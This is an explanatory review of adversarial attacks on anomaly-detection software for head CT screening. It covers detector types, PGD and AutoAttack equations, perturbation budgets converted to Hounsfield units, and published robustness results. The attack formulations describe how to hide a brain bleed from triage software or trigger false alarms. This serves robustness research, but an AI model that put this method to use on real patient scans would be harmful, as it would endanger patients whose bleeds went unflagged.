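# Adversarial attacks on anomaly detection in medical imaging: head CT and the risks for clinical screening

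## How anomaly detectors screen head CT scans

In medical imaging, anomaly detection software learns what normal scans look like and flags scans that differ. An adversarial attack deliberately changes a scan, usually too slightly for a person to see, so that the software passes a brain bleed as normal or flags a healthy scan. Head CT matters here because emergency departments depend on it and hospitals in many countries already run software on the images.

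### What the scan shows

Computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through the head from many angles and calculates how strongly each small block of tissue, called a voxel, absorbs them. A non-contrast head CT does this without injected dye. Doctors commonly order one when they suspect a problem inside the skull, because the scan is quick and most hospitals have the machine. Buchlak, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model*, report over 15 million such scans in the United States in 2016. The usual reasons for the scan in Britain are acute head injury, multiple injuries and suspected stroke, according to Pettet, West and colleagues (2024) in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*.

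The scanner expresses absorption in Hounsfield units (HU). If μ is the absorption coefficient of a voxel, then

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air),

which puts water at 0 and air at −1,000. Dense bone reaches 1,000 or more. White matter lies at roughly 20 to 30, grey matter at 35 to 45, and freshly clotted blood at about 50 to 90. Nearly everything a radiologist looks for in the brain therefore falls within a few dozen units on a scale of thousands.

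Viewers show head CT through a display window, because spreading the whole Hounsfield scale over a screen's 256 grey levels would make the brain look uniformly grey. A common brain window is centred on 40 HU and is 80 HU wide, so everything below 0 appears black, everything above 80 appears white, and each grey level in between covers about a third of a unit. Fresh blood then shows up as a bright patch, but an early stroke is much harder to see because it darkens the tissue by only a few units. Such small differences are also hard for software to capture. Walluscheck, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Generative adversarial network–based reconstruction of healthy anatomy for anomaly detection*, point out that a model of head CT has to reproduce the stark contrast between skull and brain without losing the subtle differences inside the brain.

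### From scanner to radiologist

The scanner sends its images to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores them and passes them to viewers and software. The radiologist opens each scan from a worklist, a queue that the hospital sorts by urgency and time of arrival.

Analysis software works alongside this route. Annalise Enterprise, for example, looks for signs of acute stroke. According to the summary that the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2026), published with its clearance, the software fetches brain CTs from the PACS, runs a neural network on them and, if it finds something, sends back a notification that moves the scan up the worklist. Singapore General Hospital's bleed detector, iScreen, also triggers a text message to both the neuroradiologist and the attending doctor, The Straits Times reports in *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans*.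 Both systems analyse whatever file reaches them, so the security of the PACS and the network around it affects whether anyone could alter a scan on the way.

### Learning from bleeds, or learning from normal scans

Developers usually build bleed detectors with supervised learning, in which radiologists label thousands of scans and a classifier learns to tell those with bleeds from those without. The model that Buchlak and colleagues tested recognised 144 separate findings, but training it took 212,484 head CTs, each labelled by three to eight radiologists.

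They catalogued 192 specific findings but left 48 out of the final model because they did not meet its criteria, which included having at least 50 training cases and adequate accuracy. Even with more than 200,000 scans, then, a supervised model has gaps, and conditions with few examples are likely to be among them. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to a "closed-set assumption" that the diseases a classifier encounters in use will resemble those in its training data.

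An anomaly detector learns only, or mainly, from normal scans. It needs no outlines of lesions, and it can in principle flag a disease that nobody labeled. This appeals to hospitals because a tired reader is likely to overlook a rare, unforeseen finding.

This approach leaves the definition of "abnormal" vague. Kascenas (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, shows a bleed, a blur from patient movement and a prosthetic eye as anomalies in head CT. All three differ from a normal scan, but only the bleed is an emergency. Because the detector is trained on few or no diseased scans, its developers also have little data for deciding how abnormal a scan must be before it is flagged.

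### How detectors measure abnormality

Every detector turns a scan into an anomaly score, a number that rises as the scan looks less like normal scans. The main families of detectors differ in how they compute this score.

Reconstruction methods train a network to compress normal scans into a short code and rebuild them from it. Because the network has learned to produce only healthy scans, it should turn a scan x that contains a bleed into a healthy version x̂. The difference |x − x̂| then marks the bleed, and the detector sums or averages the differences into a score. Mahé and colleagues found 33 studies of this general type in brain imaging up to December 2025. Most used MRI, and only a few used CT.

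Walluscheck and colleagues built such a system for head CT from 1,180 normal slices. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. Because fresh blood is brighter than brain tissue, they kept only the positive differences, max(x − x̂, 0), when looking for bleeds. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between a slice and its reconstruction was only slightly larger for abnormal slices (0.032) than for normal ones (0.024). Lee and colleagues built a similar detector, designed for emergency triage, with a far larger training set of over 34,000 patients.

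Detection depends heavily on the length of the code. Kascenas found in brain MRI that a longer code gave more faithful reconstructions, but beyond a certain point the network also reproduced the tumours, and detection got worse.

**Distance to stored normal features.** Here a network that has already learned to analyse images converts each patch of a scan into a list of numbers, its features. The detector keeps a memory bank of features from normal scans and measures how far each new patch lies from its nearest neighbours in the bank. A k-nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the k closest entries. PatchCore, a method from industrial inspection, thins the bank to a representative subset and bases the score for the whole image on its most unusual patch:

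score(x) = max over patches p of [ min over stored features m of ‖f(p) − m‖ ],

where f(p) stands for the features of patch p. (The full method also adjusts this value for how crowded the bank is around the nearest entry.)

Developers can also create artificial anomalies in normal scans, for instance by pasting in foreign patches or scrambling pixels, and train a network to find them. This turns the task into ordinary classification and requires no diseased scans. However, the network may learn to detect only the kinds of anomaly it was trained on. A network that Kascenas trained to find circles of shuffled pixels failed to detect circles of uniform brightness.

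**Image-text models** learn from large collections of captioned images and place pictures and sentences in a shared feature space. A user writes descriptions of a normal and an abnormal brain, and the score reflects which description is closer to the scan. The method needs few or no normal scans. It fits the definition of an anomaly detector only loosely, since the training captions may well have described diseased images.

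No family of detectors is best in every respect. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six detectors on almost 3,000 MRI scans of healthy people and tested them on strokes, tumours, multiple sclerosis and other lesions. Disyre, which combines reconstruction with artificial anomalies, performed best overall. Detectors based on stored or reconstructed features missed more of the small lesions but were mostly more robust to unfamiliar scanners. These results come from MRI, so the ranking may not hold for CT.

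### Scores, thresholds and error rates

To act on a score, a clinic needs a threshold, the value above which it treats a scan as abnormal. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the software flags, and specificity is the share of normal scans that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, compared supervised products, not anomaly detectors, on 3,902 emergency head CTs from a Stockholm hospital. Of these scans, 176 showed a bleed. The best product, made by Aidoc, detected 159 of them (90.3% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 39 of the 3,726 scans without a bleed (99.0% specificity). Because bleeds are rare, those 39 false alarms made up a fifth of all its alarms. The other two products, whose makers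 asked to remain anonymous, detected fewer than two thirds of the bleeds.

False-positive and false-negative rates are easy to confuse. The Straits Times reports that iScreen has a sensitivity of 93.1%, which means the software missed 6.9% of bleeds. The newspaper mistakenly describes that 6.9% as false positives.

Researchers often prefer to evaluate detectors by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal scan scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC is a fair summary of how well a detector ranks scans, but it can overstate how well the detector will perform in a hospital, which has to run it at one fixed threshold. Some studies compute the AUROC over voxels, others over slices or whole patients, and Mahé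 and colleagues warn against comparing the results.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between groups of people. Frotscher and colleagues set one for each detector on a mixed validation set and then applied it to three groups of healthy people. The false positive rate differed widely between the groups. In another group, it rose with age and was higher in men. Mahé and colleagues note that several research teams chose their thresholds after testing, using the same images on which they reported accuracy, which hospitals cannot do.

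### A detector in the reading room

The clearest example of an anomaly detector for head CT comes from a Munich study, *Faster and Better* (Finck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2022). The tool it tested is simpler than most of those above.

The developers began with 191 normal head CTs. They aligned every scan to a common template, so that a given voxel marked the same place in every brain. For each voxel they fitted a bell curve to the 191 values and took an upper and a lower bound from it. Together these bounds form an atlas of normal ranges. The software aligns a new scan to the same template and marks each voxel outside its range as an outlier. The anomaly score is

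s = (number of outlier voxels) / (number of voxels in the brain),

which runs from 0 to 1. The tool then applies two thresholds. Above the upper one it labels the scan "pathological" and shows the outliers as a coloured map; below the lower one it labels the scan "normal"; anything in between is "inconclusive". The team had set both thresholds on 61 other scans from the same scanner, with the aim of as few false alarms as possible while no diseased scan received the "normal" label.

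Small lesions barely change a score of this kind. If the bounds enclose 95% of normal values, about 5% of the voxels in a healthy brain count as outliers. A one-millilitre bleed in a brain of well over 1,000 millilitres adds less than 0.1 percentage points to that figure. A large bleed, or one that distorts the brain's shape, changes the score far more.

The reader study used 80 scans, 40 normal and 40 with tumours, strokes, bleeds or a few other conditions. On its own, the tool labelled all 40 diseased scans "pathological", 20 of the normal scans "normal" and the other 20 "inconclusive". Four neuroradiologists then read all 80 scans twice, once with the tool and once without, four weeks apart.

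| 320 readings by four radiologists | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scans called pathological | 10 | 3 |
| Diseased scans called normal | 1 | 0 |
| Individual findings missed, of 356 | 30 | 17 |
| Mean reading time per scan | 65.1 s | 54.9 s |

With the tool, the average reading time for normal scans fell from 59.6 to 46.3 seconds, but the average for "inconclusive" scans barely changed (56.3 seconds without the tool, 55.5 with it). Since half of the normal scans were "inconclusive", these averages imply that reading time for the scans with a green "normal" label fell from about 63 seconds to about 37. The radiologists still opened every scan, but they seem to have relied heavily on the label.

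The results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. All 80 scans came from one scanner, and the team had tuned the thresholds for that scanner model. Zero misses in 40 diseased scans is still compatible with a true miss rate of around 7%. Half of the scans were normal, whereas Finck and colleagues cite figures of up to 80% in routine practice. The readers chose their diagnoses from a list that contained only the conditions in the study, so the experiment did not test whether the software helps with unforeseen findings, which is the main argument for anomaly detection. Several authors worked for deepC, the company that owns the software.

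### Three uses, and what hospitals run today

What an error costs depends on the job a hospital gives the software.

The most modest use of the software is to move suspicious scans up the worklist. A radiologist still reads every scan. Annalise Enterprise never lowers a scan's priority, and its FDA summary states that the absence of an alert does not exclude a stroke. Reordering can speed up detection. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026), a review, cites one hospital deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19.

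Assisting a reader goes further, because the radiologist sees the software's result while judging the scan. Finck and colleagues tested this use, as did Buchlak and colleagues with their supervised model. In Buchlak's study, 32 radiologists raised their average AUROC from 73% to 79% across 22 broad groups of findings.

Ruling scans out means that the software clears a normal scan and no radiologist reads it. Researchers have pursued this mostly for chest X-rays, the subject of *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026). It remains contentious even there, as the title of a British paper suggests. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) ask whether "we can take the human out of the loop". For brain bleeds on CT, Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted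 Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, rejected autonomous use after a trial at several hospitals, citing false alarms, which the software raised on 12.65% of scans without a bleed. The 45 bleeds it missed, all of which radiologists caught, are more worrying for ruling scans out.

Recent sources show that worklist and alerting tools are in routine use for head CT. Järlevi and colleagues report that their three products are in clinical use around the world, and iScreen is live in Singapore. In November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared another bleed detector, Scaida BrainCT-ICH, as triage and notification software. Järlevi's team also plans to use the Aidoc product in its own hospital to assist radiologists. There is no comparable record of software being used to rule out head CTs without a human reader.

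Aidoc's software, its two anonymous competitors and Annalise Enterprise are all supervised classifiers, trained on scans that radiologists had labelled. These four products are not the whole market, but they suggest that anomaly detectors for head CT are still used more in research than in emergency departments. Experiments that fool an anomaly detector therefore apply most directly to systems that hospitals might adopt, and only by analogy to the ones they already use.

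## How an attack hides an abnormal scan or triggers a false alarm

To change a detector's result, an attacker has to move the anomaly score across the threshold using pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call these changes a perturbation. A hiding attack lowers the score of an abnormal scan, and a false-alarm attack raises the score of a normal one.

### The attacker's problem

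Let x be the original scan, with every pixel scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the perturbation, and let S be the anomaly score. The attacker looks for the δ that makes

β · S(x + δ)

as large as possible while |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. The direction β is +1 for a false-alarm attack and −1 for a hiding attack. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. On an ordinary 8-bit image, a budget of 2/255 lets each pixel move up or down by two grey levels. The result must also remain a valid image, with no pixel below 0 or above 1.

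The budget limits how much each pixel can change but not how many can change, and an attacker normally alters nearly all of them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this kind of limit as a stand-in for visual similarity in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and left better measures to future research. The budget rules out tampering such as painting over a bleed, which would change some pixels by far more than ε.

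### Following the gradient

An image of 224 × 224 pixels has too many possible perturbations to try one by one, so the attacker uses the gradient of the score. The gradient, written ∇S, contains the rate at which the score rises as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker can compute it in a single backward pass through the network, an operation also used in training. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal parameters, but black-box attacks work without it.

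The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction increased a classifier's error. One step works well if the score changes along a nearly straight line, but the gradient at the starting point can mislead if the score curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Killing It with Zero-Shot*, applied it directly to an anomaly score:

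x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · β · sign(∇S(x(t))) ]

Here x(t) is the scan after t steps and α is the step size. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has changed by more than the budget to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a pixel began at 0.500 and the budget is 0.008, the projection changes a value of 0.510 to 0.508.

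For head CT images, the same study set ε to 2/255, which allowed each pixel to change by up to two grey levels in either direction. The attack started at a random point within this limit and took 100 steps of size α = 2.5 × ε/100, or a twentieth of a grey level. That many steps can move a pixel five grey levels, enough to cross the permitted band of four. *RODEO*, a related paper by Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), used 1,000 steps and ten random starts.

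Starting an attack from more random points guards against an unlucky run, but it may add little. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images of digits and everyday objects. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but nearly all did about the same damage. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better.

### Different scores, different weak points

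The same update works on most of the detectors described earlier, because their scores change smoothly with the pixels. For a reconstruction method, the attacker follows the gradient of the difference between the scan and its reconstruction. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, point out that the comparison must use the attacked image and its own reconstruction, since the detector never sees the original. For a memory-bank method, the attacker computes the gradient of the distances back through the feature network to the pixels, and changes only the pixels.

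PGD does not work directly on the Munich atlas tool, because a tiny change to one voxel usually leaves the tool's count of outliers unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. This offers little protection, because an attacker could replace the count with a smooth quantity, such as each voxel's distance from its bound, and attack that.

Triggering a false alarm should be easier than hiding an abnormal scan. PatchCore scores an image by its most unusual patch, so a false-alarm attack has to make only one patch look abnormal, whereas a hiding attack has to lower the score of every patch that shows the bleed and keep the scores of all the others low. Similarly, with reconstruction methods, it should be easier to spoil the reconstruction of a healthy brain than to make a network reproduce a lesion it was never trained to reconstruct.

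Lo and colleagues compared the two attacks on handwritten digits, treating one digit as normal and the rest as anomalies. An undefended reconstruction detector had an AUROC of 96.4% on clean images. False-alarm attacks alone cut it to 16.7%, while hiding attacks alone cut it only to 93.9%. Attacking both normal and anomalous images lowered it to 5.1%, far worse than guessing. Hiding attacks did more harm on small colour photographs, reducing an already poor AUROC of 55.0% to 33.2%, but false-alarm attacks reduced it much further, to 11.1%.

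These are toy images, and a bleed may be easier or harder to hide than a wrong digit. The finding still affects how to read the head CT results, because both papers by Mirzaei's group attacked normal and abnormal images together. An AUROC near zero under that test means that abnormal scans almost always receive lower anomaly scores than normal ones, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could push a bleed below a fixed threshold.

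### Attacking the map of suspicious regions

Many detectors also produce a map M that gives every part of the scan its own score. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, extended PGD to these maps by giving each location its own direction: Y = +1 where the tissue is normal and Y = −1 where it is abnormal. PGD needs a single number to increase, so the attacker can add up the signed map values,

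J(x) = Σ Yᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ(x),

and follow the gradient of J instead of S. If the attack succeeds, the bleed fades from the map and healthy tissue lights up.

Such a map would mislead a radiologist about where to look, but it might not hide that the scan is abnormal. *PatchGuard*'s detector averages the five highest patch scores to score the whole image, so newly highlighted healthy tissue could keep that score high. Nafez and colleagues describe an alternative that lowers the scores of abnormal regions and leaves normal ones unchanged, which makes the map of a diseased scan resemble that of a healthy one. They consider it a much less effective test of localisation, which is reasonable because it corrupts less of the map, but it is more useful to an attacker who wants a bleed to go unread.

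### What AutoAttack adds

A failed attack may mean that the detector is robust or that the attack was weak. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified several reasons ordinary PGD can fail. Its step size is fixed, so a poor choice can leave it stuck, and it doesn't adjust based on whether its steps are helping. The usual classification loss also flattens out when a model is extremely confident. In one image classifier they tested, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel, so PGD barely worked until they rescaled the model's outputs.

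Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and check progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps have helped, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and resume from the best image so far.
- FAB, a white-box attack, searches for the smallest change that alters the decision.
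- Square Attack, a black-box attack, tries up to 5,000 changes and looks only at the outputs.

A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, found lower robustness than the papers had reported. They recommend the set as a minimum test for new defences, but do not consider it the strongest possible attack.

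AutoAttack does not carry over to anomaly detectors intact. One of its PGD versions uses a loss built from a classifier's outputs z, in its basic form

−(z_y − largest other output) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the output for the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest outputs. Dividing by that gap makes the loss immune to rescaling, but an anomaly detector has a single score and no third output. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei and colleagues left this part out, while Nafez and colleagues replaced it with ordinary PGD. An "AutoAttack" result for a head CT detector therefore comes from a somewhat less varied set of attacks than the name implies.

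### Why tiny changes add up

It may seem odd that changes of two grey levels can overturn a result. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with the simplest possible score, a weighted sum of the pixels:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

To raise s, the attacker adds ε to the brightness of every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative weight. Each pixel then adds ε·|wᵢ| to s. If the weights have an average absolute value of m, the total shift over n pixels is ε · m · n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

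Some illustrative arithmetic shows the scale. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 50,176. With an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 2/255, the score shifts by

(2/255) × 0.01 × 50,176 ≈ 3.9.

The significance of a 3.9 shift depends on how much scores normally vary. If the pixels varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, and all weights had the same size, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the attack would shift a score by almost nine standard deviations. Real scans are less favourable to the attacker because neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together, which widens the natural spread of scores, and because pixels that are already black or white can move in only one direction. If half the pixels were already black or white, and the attack could not move half of those, the shift would fall to about 3.

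The same sum also gives the change per pixel needed for a particular effect. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for reversing the sign of a linear score by changing every pixel by an equal amount. By the same reasoning, shifting the score in this example by 1 requires a change of about 0.002 per pixel, or half a grey level.

Although real detectors are not weighted sums, Goodfellow's team argued that neural networks respond to small input changes much as weighted sums do, because developers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. They supported this with a one-step attack that changed a large network's classification of a photograph with a budget of only 0.007 per pixel.

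### The budget in Hounsfield units

Papers on these attacks express the budget as a fraction of the image's intensity range, so its size in Hounsfield units (HU) depends on the display window. The HU values here are calculated from those fractions, not measured in a study. In the 80 HU brain window, 2/255 is about 0.6 HU and 8/255, the budget used in *PatchGuard*, is about 2.5 HU. For a detector with an input range of −1,000 to 1,000 HU, the same budgets would be about 16 and 63 HU. A change of 63 HU exceeds the usual difference between grey matter and fresh blood.

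Even in the brain window, 2.5 HU is not negligible compared with the faint darkening of an early stroke. The smaller budget is well below the differences a reader looks for, and also below the scanner's noise, which in head CT typically has a standard deviation of a few HU per voxel, depending on dose, slice thickness and image processing.

A detector can tolerate such noise and still fail under a smaller attack, because the noise is not aligned with the detector's weights and its effects on the weighted sum mostly cancel out. In the linear example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 HU would typically shift the score by about 0.11. The attack changes each pixel by less than a sixth as much, yet shifts the score 35 times as far. This ratio would differ in real CT images, where noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels.

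CT files usually store whole Hounsfield units (HU), but one grey level of an 8-bit brain window is only 0.31 HU. If someone computed an attack on the 8-bit image and wrote it back into the stored scan, a change of one grey level would round to zero. A change of two levels, or 0.63 HU, would round up to 1 HU, which is 3.2/255 and exceeds the 2/255 limit. A strict limit of 2/255 would therefore rule out any change to stored values inside the window, while a limit of 8/255 would allow changes of 1 or 2 HU.

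Rounding could therefore weaken or distort an attack designed for ordinary image files, and results at 2/255 do not transfer directly to stored scans. But rounding is a poor defence, because an attacker could compute the perturbation in whole units from the start. A maximum change of 1 HU per pixel, still below typical noise, would shift the linear score by 6.3. Resizing also restores some of the fine control that rounding removes. If software shrinks a slice from 512 × 512 pixels to 224 × 224, each new pixel combines about five stored ones, so changing only some of them by one unit produces a fractional change. Only experiments on original scans could show how much of an attack's effect remains after these steps in a real detector.

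### What a detector never learns from normal scans

Training on normal scans teaches a detector to give those scans low scores. It does not directly control how the score changes when a scan with a bleed is slightly altered, so nothing in training prevents a small perturbation from lowering that score. Ordinary training does not protect normal scans from perturbations either, but developers can attack those scans themselves and train the detector to keep their scores low. Without abnormal scans, they cannot train against a hiding attack in the same way. Mirzaei and colleagues, in *RODEO*, and Nafez and colleagues both see this as a central obstacle to making anomaly detectors robust.

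When Lo and colleagues trained the reconstruction detector on attacked normal digits, its AUROC rose from 16.7% to 74.5% under false-alarm attacks but fell from 93.9% to 75.3% under hiding attacks. The researchers attribute the second drop to the detector adapting too closely to attacked normal images. AUROC under hiding attacks also fell on pictures of clothing, from 78.8% to 67.7%, but hardly changed on small colour photographs.

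Small perturbations also fooled the classifiers that Goodfellow's and Mądry's teams attacked, which had been trained on labelled examples of every class, so training only on normal scans is not the root of the problem. A supervised bleed detector could have the same weakness, but its developers have scans of real bleeds that they can perturb and train on, while the developers of an anomaly detector must first find or invent a substitute.

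## The view that detectors are unsafe for screening as built

On this view, a high AUROC on ordinary scans does not show that a detector is safe, because an attacker can reverse its results with changes that no radiologist would see. Mirzaei and colleagues, in *Killing It with Zero-Shot* and *RODEO*, and Nafez and colleagues, in *PatchGuard*, make most of the case.

Some detectors separate normal from abnormal images almost perfectly on public test sets, but under attack they rate the normal image as more abnormal in nearly every pair of one normal and one abnormal image. Detectors built on quite different principles fail this way, and high accuracy on clean images does not protect them. Both groups therefore argue that developers should accept somewhat lower accuracy on clean images in return for robustness.

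Neither group studied screening in a hospital. They tested detectors on medical images and photographs of factory parts, so applying their results to head CT screening requires extrapolation. They also have an interest in the outcome, since each paper introduces a new robust detector that looks better if its rivals do badly. The groups are not independent, because Mohammad Hossein Rohban of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran is an author of all three papers. However, a separate team, Lo and colleagues, had already found the same kind of collapse in performance on handwritten digits.

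### The test images

The evidence on head CT comes from the 200 images in the Head-CT set, which Felipe Kitamura published in 2018 on Kaggle, a website for sharing data. On Kaggle's *Head CT* page, Kitamura describes having trouble getting data for some first experiments with deep learning in radiology, and downloading public images from Google Images instead. The set has 100 normal slices and 100 that show a bleed, each from a different person, so it contains no full scans. The labels do not distinguish types of bleed.

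None of the three attack papers uses the much better dataset that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) assembled in 2019. It contains more than 25,000 head CT exams from four research institutions, labelled for bleeds by over 60 volunteer radiologists.

Web pictures are an unreliable basis for judging a detector. If the normal slices and the bleeds came from different websites, they may differ in cropping, contrast or lettering, and a detector could partly separate them by source, which would inflate its score on unperturbed images. The display windows are also unknown, so nobody can convert the perturbation budget into Hounsfield units.

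The BrainMRI set is larger but has similar weaknesses. *Robust Brain MRI Image Classification with SIBOW-SVM* (2023) lists 3,264 JPEG images: 926 gliomas, 937 meningiomas, 901 pituitary tumours and 500 normal brains, in slices taken along three planes. *AI-Enhanced Virtual Biopsies for Brain Tumor Diagnosis in Low Resource Settings* (2025) points out that the set does not record which MRI sequence, or scanner setting, produced each image. The images later went into a bigger Kaggle collection, and *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that the sources of that collection never published who labelled the images or how. Mirzaei's team also reports results on a "Tumor" set that appears to be this bigger collection, so the team's two sets of MRI results probably overlap.

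BraTS2021 comes closest to clinical data. It contains 1,251 MRI cases, each with four types of image and a voxel-by-voxel outline of the tumour. Nafez and colleagues used only the FLAIR images, on which tumours stand out well. Their detector takes 224 × 224 pixel images, so it processes each 3D volume one slice at a time. Every BraTS patient has a brain tumour, so the "normal" slices presumably come from parts of the brain that the tumour did not reach. A detector trained on them may not have learned what a healthy person's brain looks like.

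### Results for detectors without defences

The table shows how detectors with no special defence performed on Head-CT. The results at a budget of 2/255 come from Mirzaei and colleagues, who took the EXOE figures from the *RODEO* experiments and the other figures from *Killing It with Zero-Shot*. The results at 8/255 come from Nafez and colleagues. All the attacks used PGD with full access to the model.

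| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | Budget (ε) | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Distance to stored normal features | 2/255 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| k-nearest-neighbour | Distance to stored normal features | 2/255 | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| EXOE | Image-text model | 2/255 | 82.4% | 0.1% |
| Transformaly | Features from two networks | 2/255 | 78.1% | 6.4% |
| GLASS | Training on artificial anomalies | 8/255 | 94.7% | 8.7% |
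| GLAD | Reconstruction | 8/255 | 93.1% | 14.2% |
| PatchCore | Distance to stored normal features | 8/255 | 92.4% | 5.1% |
| ReContrast | Reconstruction | 8/255 | 86.1% | 6.3% |

This evidence is persuasive mainly because it covers a range of detectors. Those based on reconstruction, artificial anomalies and image-text models all failed, as did PatchCore, so the failures can't be explained only by PatchCore's reliance on the single most unusual patch, though that might have explained its failure alone. EXOE builds on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, so a large and varied training set did not prevent failure either. GLAD scored highest, but its 14.2% is still far below the 50% that guessing would give.

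Stronger attacks changed little because an attack needing fairly little computation had already done nearly all the damage. AutoAttack lowered PatchCore from 1.5% to 0.0% and Transformaly from 6.4% to 3.2%. The longer PGD attack that Mirzaei and colleagues ran in *RODEO* left PatchCore at 1.3%.

The MRI results are similar. The detector MSAD had the best clean score on BrainMRI, 99.9%, and fell to 1.7% at the smaller budget. On BraTS2021, at the larger budget, GLASS fell from 95.7% to 7.2%. Attacks also ruined the maps that show where an abnormality lies. PatchCore's AUROC for locating tumours in BraTS2021 dropped from 96.9% to 4.5%, so healthy tissue almost always scored higher than tumour. Nafez and colleagues report similar drops for locating bleeds in Head-CT, but it is unclear what they compared the maps with, because Kaggle's description mentions only a file of labels and no outlines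 of the bleeds.

Training a detector on abnormal images is evidently not enough to make it recognise anomalies that an attacker has altered. Mirzaei's team trained its own detector on generated abnormal images without adversarial training, and the detector's Head-CT AUROC fell from 96.1% to 0.0% under attack. A version of the *PatchGuard* detector, also trained on artificial anomalies but no attacked images, fell from 97.1% to 10.7% on BraTS2021.

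PatchCore appears twice in the table, and the attack with the larger budget did less damage. That should not happen if the tests were otherwise the same, because any perturbation that fits within a budget of 2/255 also fits within 8/255. The tests must have differed in the detector setup, the data or the attack, so the upper and lower halves of the table are not directly comparable.

The two papers by Mirzaei's team also describe a general procedure that treats each class in a dataset as "normal" in turn and averages the results. If the team followed it for Head-CT, each figure is the average of results from a detector trained on healthy brains, which would resemble a screening tool, and one trained on bleeds, which would not, because it had to flag healthy brains as abnormal.

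Some detectors also scored poorly on clean images. On Head-CT, MSAD reached only 59.4% and DeepSVDD, another well-known detector, reached 62.5%, so both would be unfit for screening even if nobody attacked them.

### From AUROC to missed bleeds

The researchers attacked normal and abnormal images together, so an attacked AUROC of 1.5% does not mean that attackers hid 98.5% of the bleeds. *RODEO*, by Mirzaei and colleagues, notes that some detectors did worse in its tests than in their original publications, partly because some earlier researchers had attacked only normal or only abnormal images.

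A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose normal scans have anomaly scores that follow a bell curve centred on 0, abnormal scans have scores centred on 3, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random abnormal score and a random normal one then has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ(3/√2) ≈ 98%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A clinic that tolerates false alarms on 5% of normal scans would set its threshold at 1.645. It would miss the abnormal scans that score lower, which is Φ(1.645 − 3), or about 9% of them.

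Now let a hiding attack lower every abnormal score by h, and a false-alarm attack raise every normal score by f. Then

- AUROC = Φ((3 − h − f)/√2)
- missed abnormal scans = Φ(1.645 − 3 + h)
- false alarms = 1 − Φ(1.645 − f)

| Attack | h | f | AUROC | Abnormal scans missed | Normal scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 98% | 9% | 5% |
| Hiding only | 3 | 0 | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| Both, equally strong | 3 | 3 | 2% | 95% | 91% |
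| Both, mostly false alarms | 1 | 5 | 2% | 36% | almost 100% |
| Both, mostly hiding | 5 | 1 | 2% | almost 100% | 26% |

When an attack only hides abnormalities, abnormal scans score exactly like normal ones, so the AUROC is 50% and the clinic misses 95% of the abnormal scans. Adding an equally strong false-alarm attack lowers the AUROC to 2%, which seems much more alarming, but it hides no additional bleeds.

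The last three rows all have an AUROC of 2%, but the share of missed scans ranges from 36% to almost 100%. This is because the AUROC depends only on the sum of h and f, while the share of missed scans depends on h alone. Working out that share from the AUROC requires knowing how the attack divided its effect between h and f.

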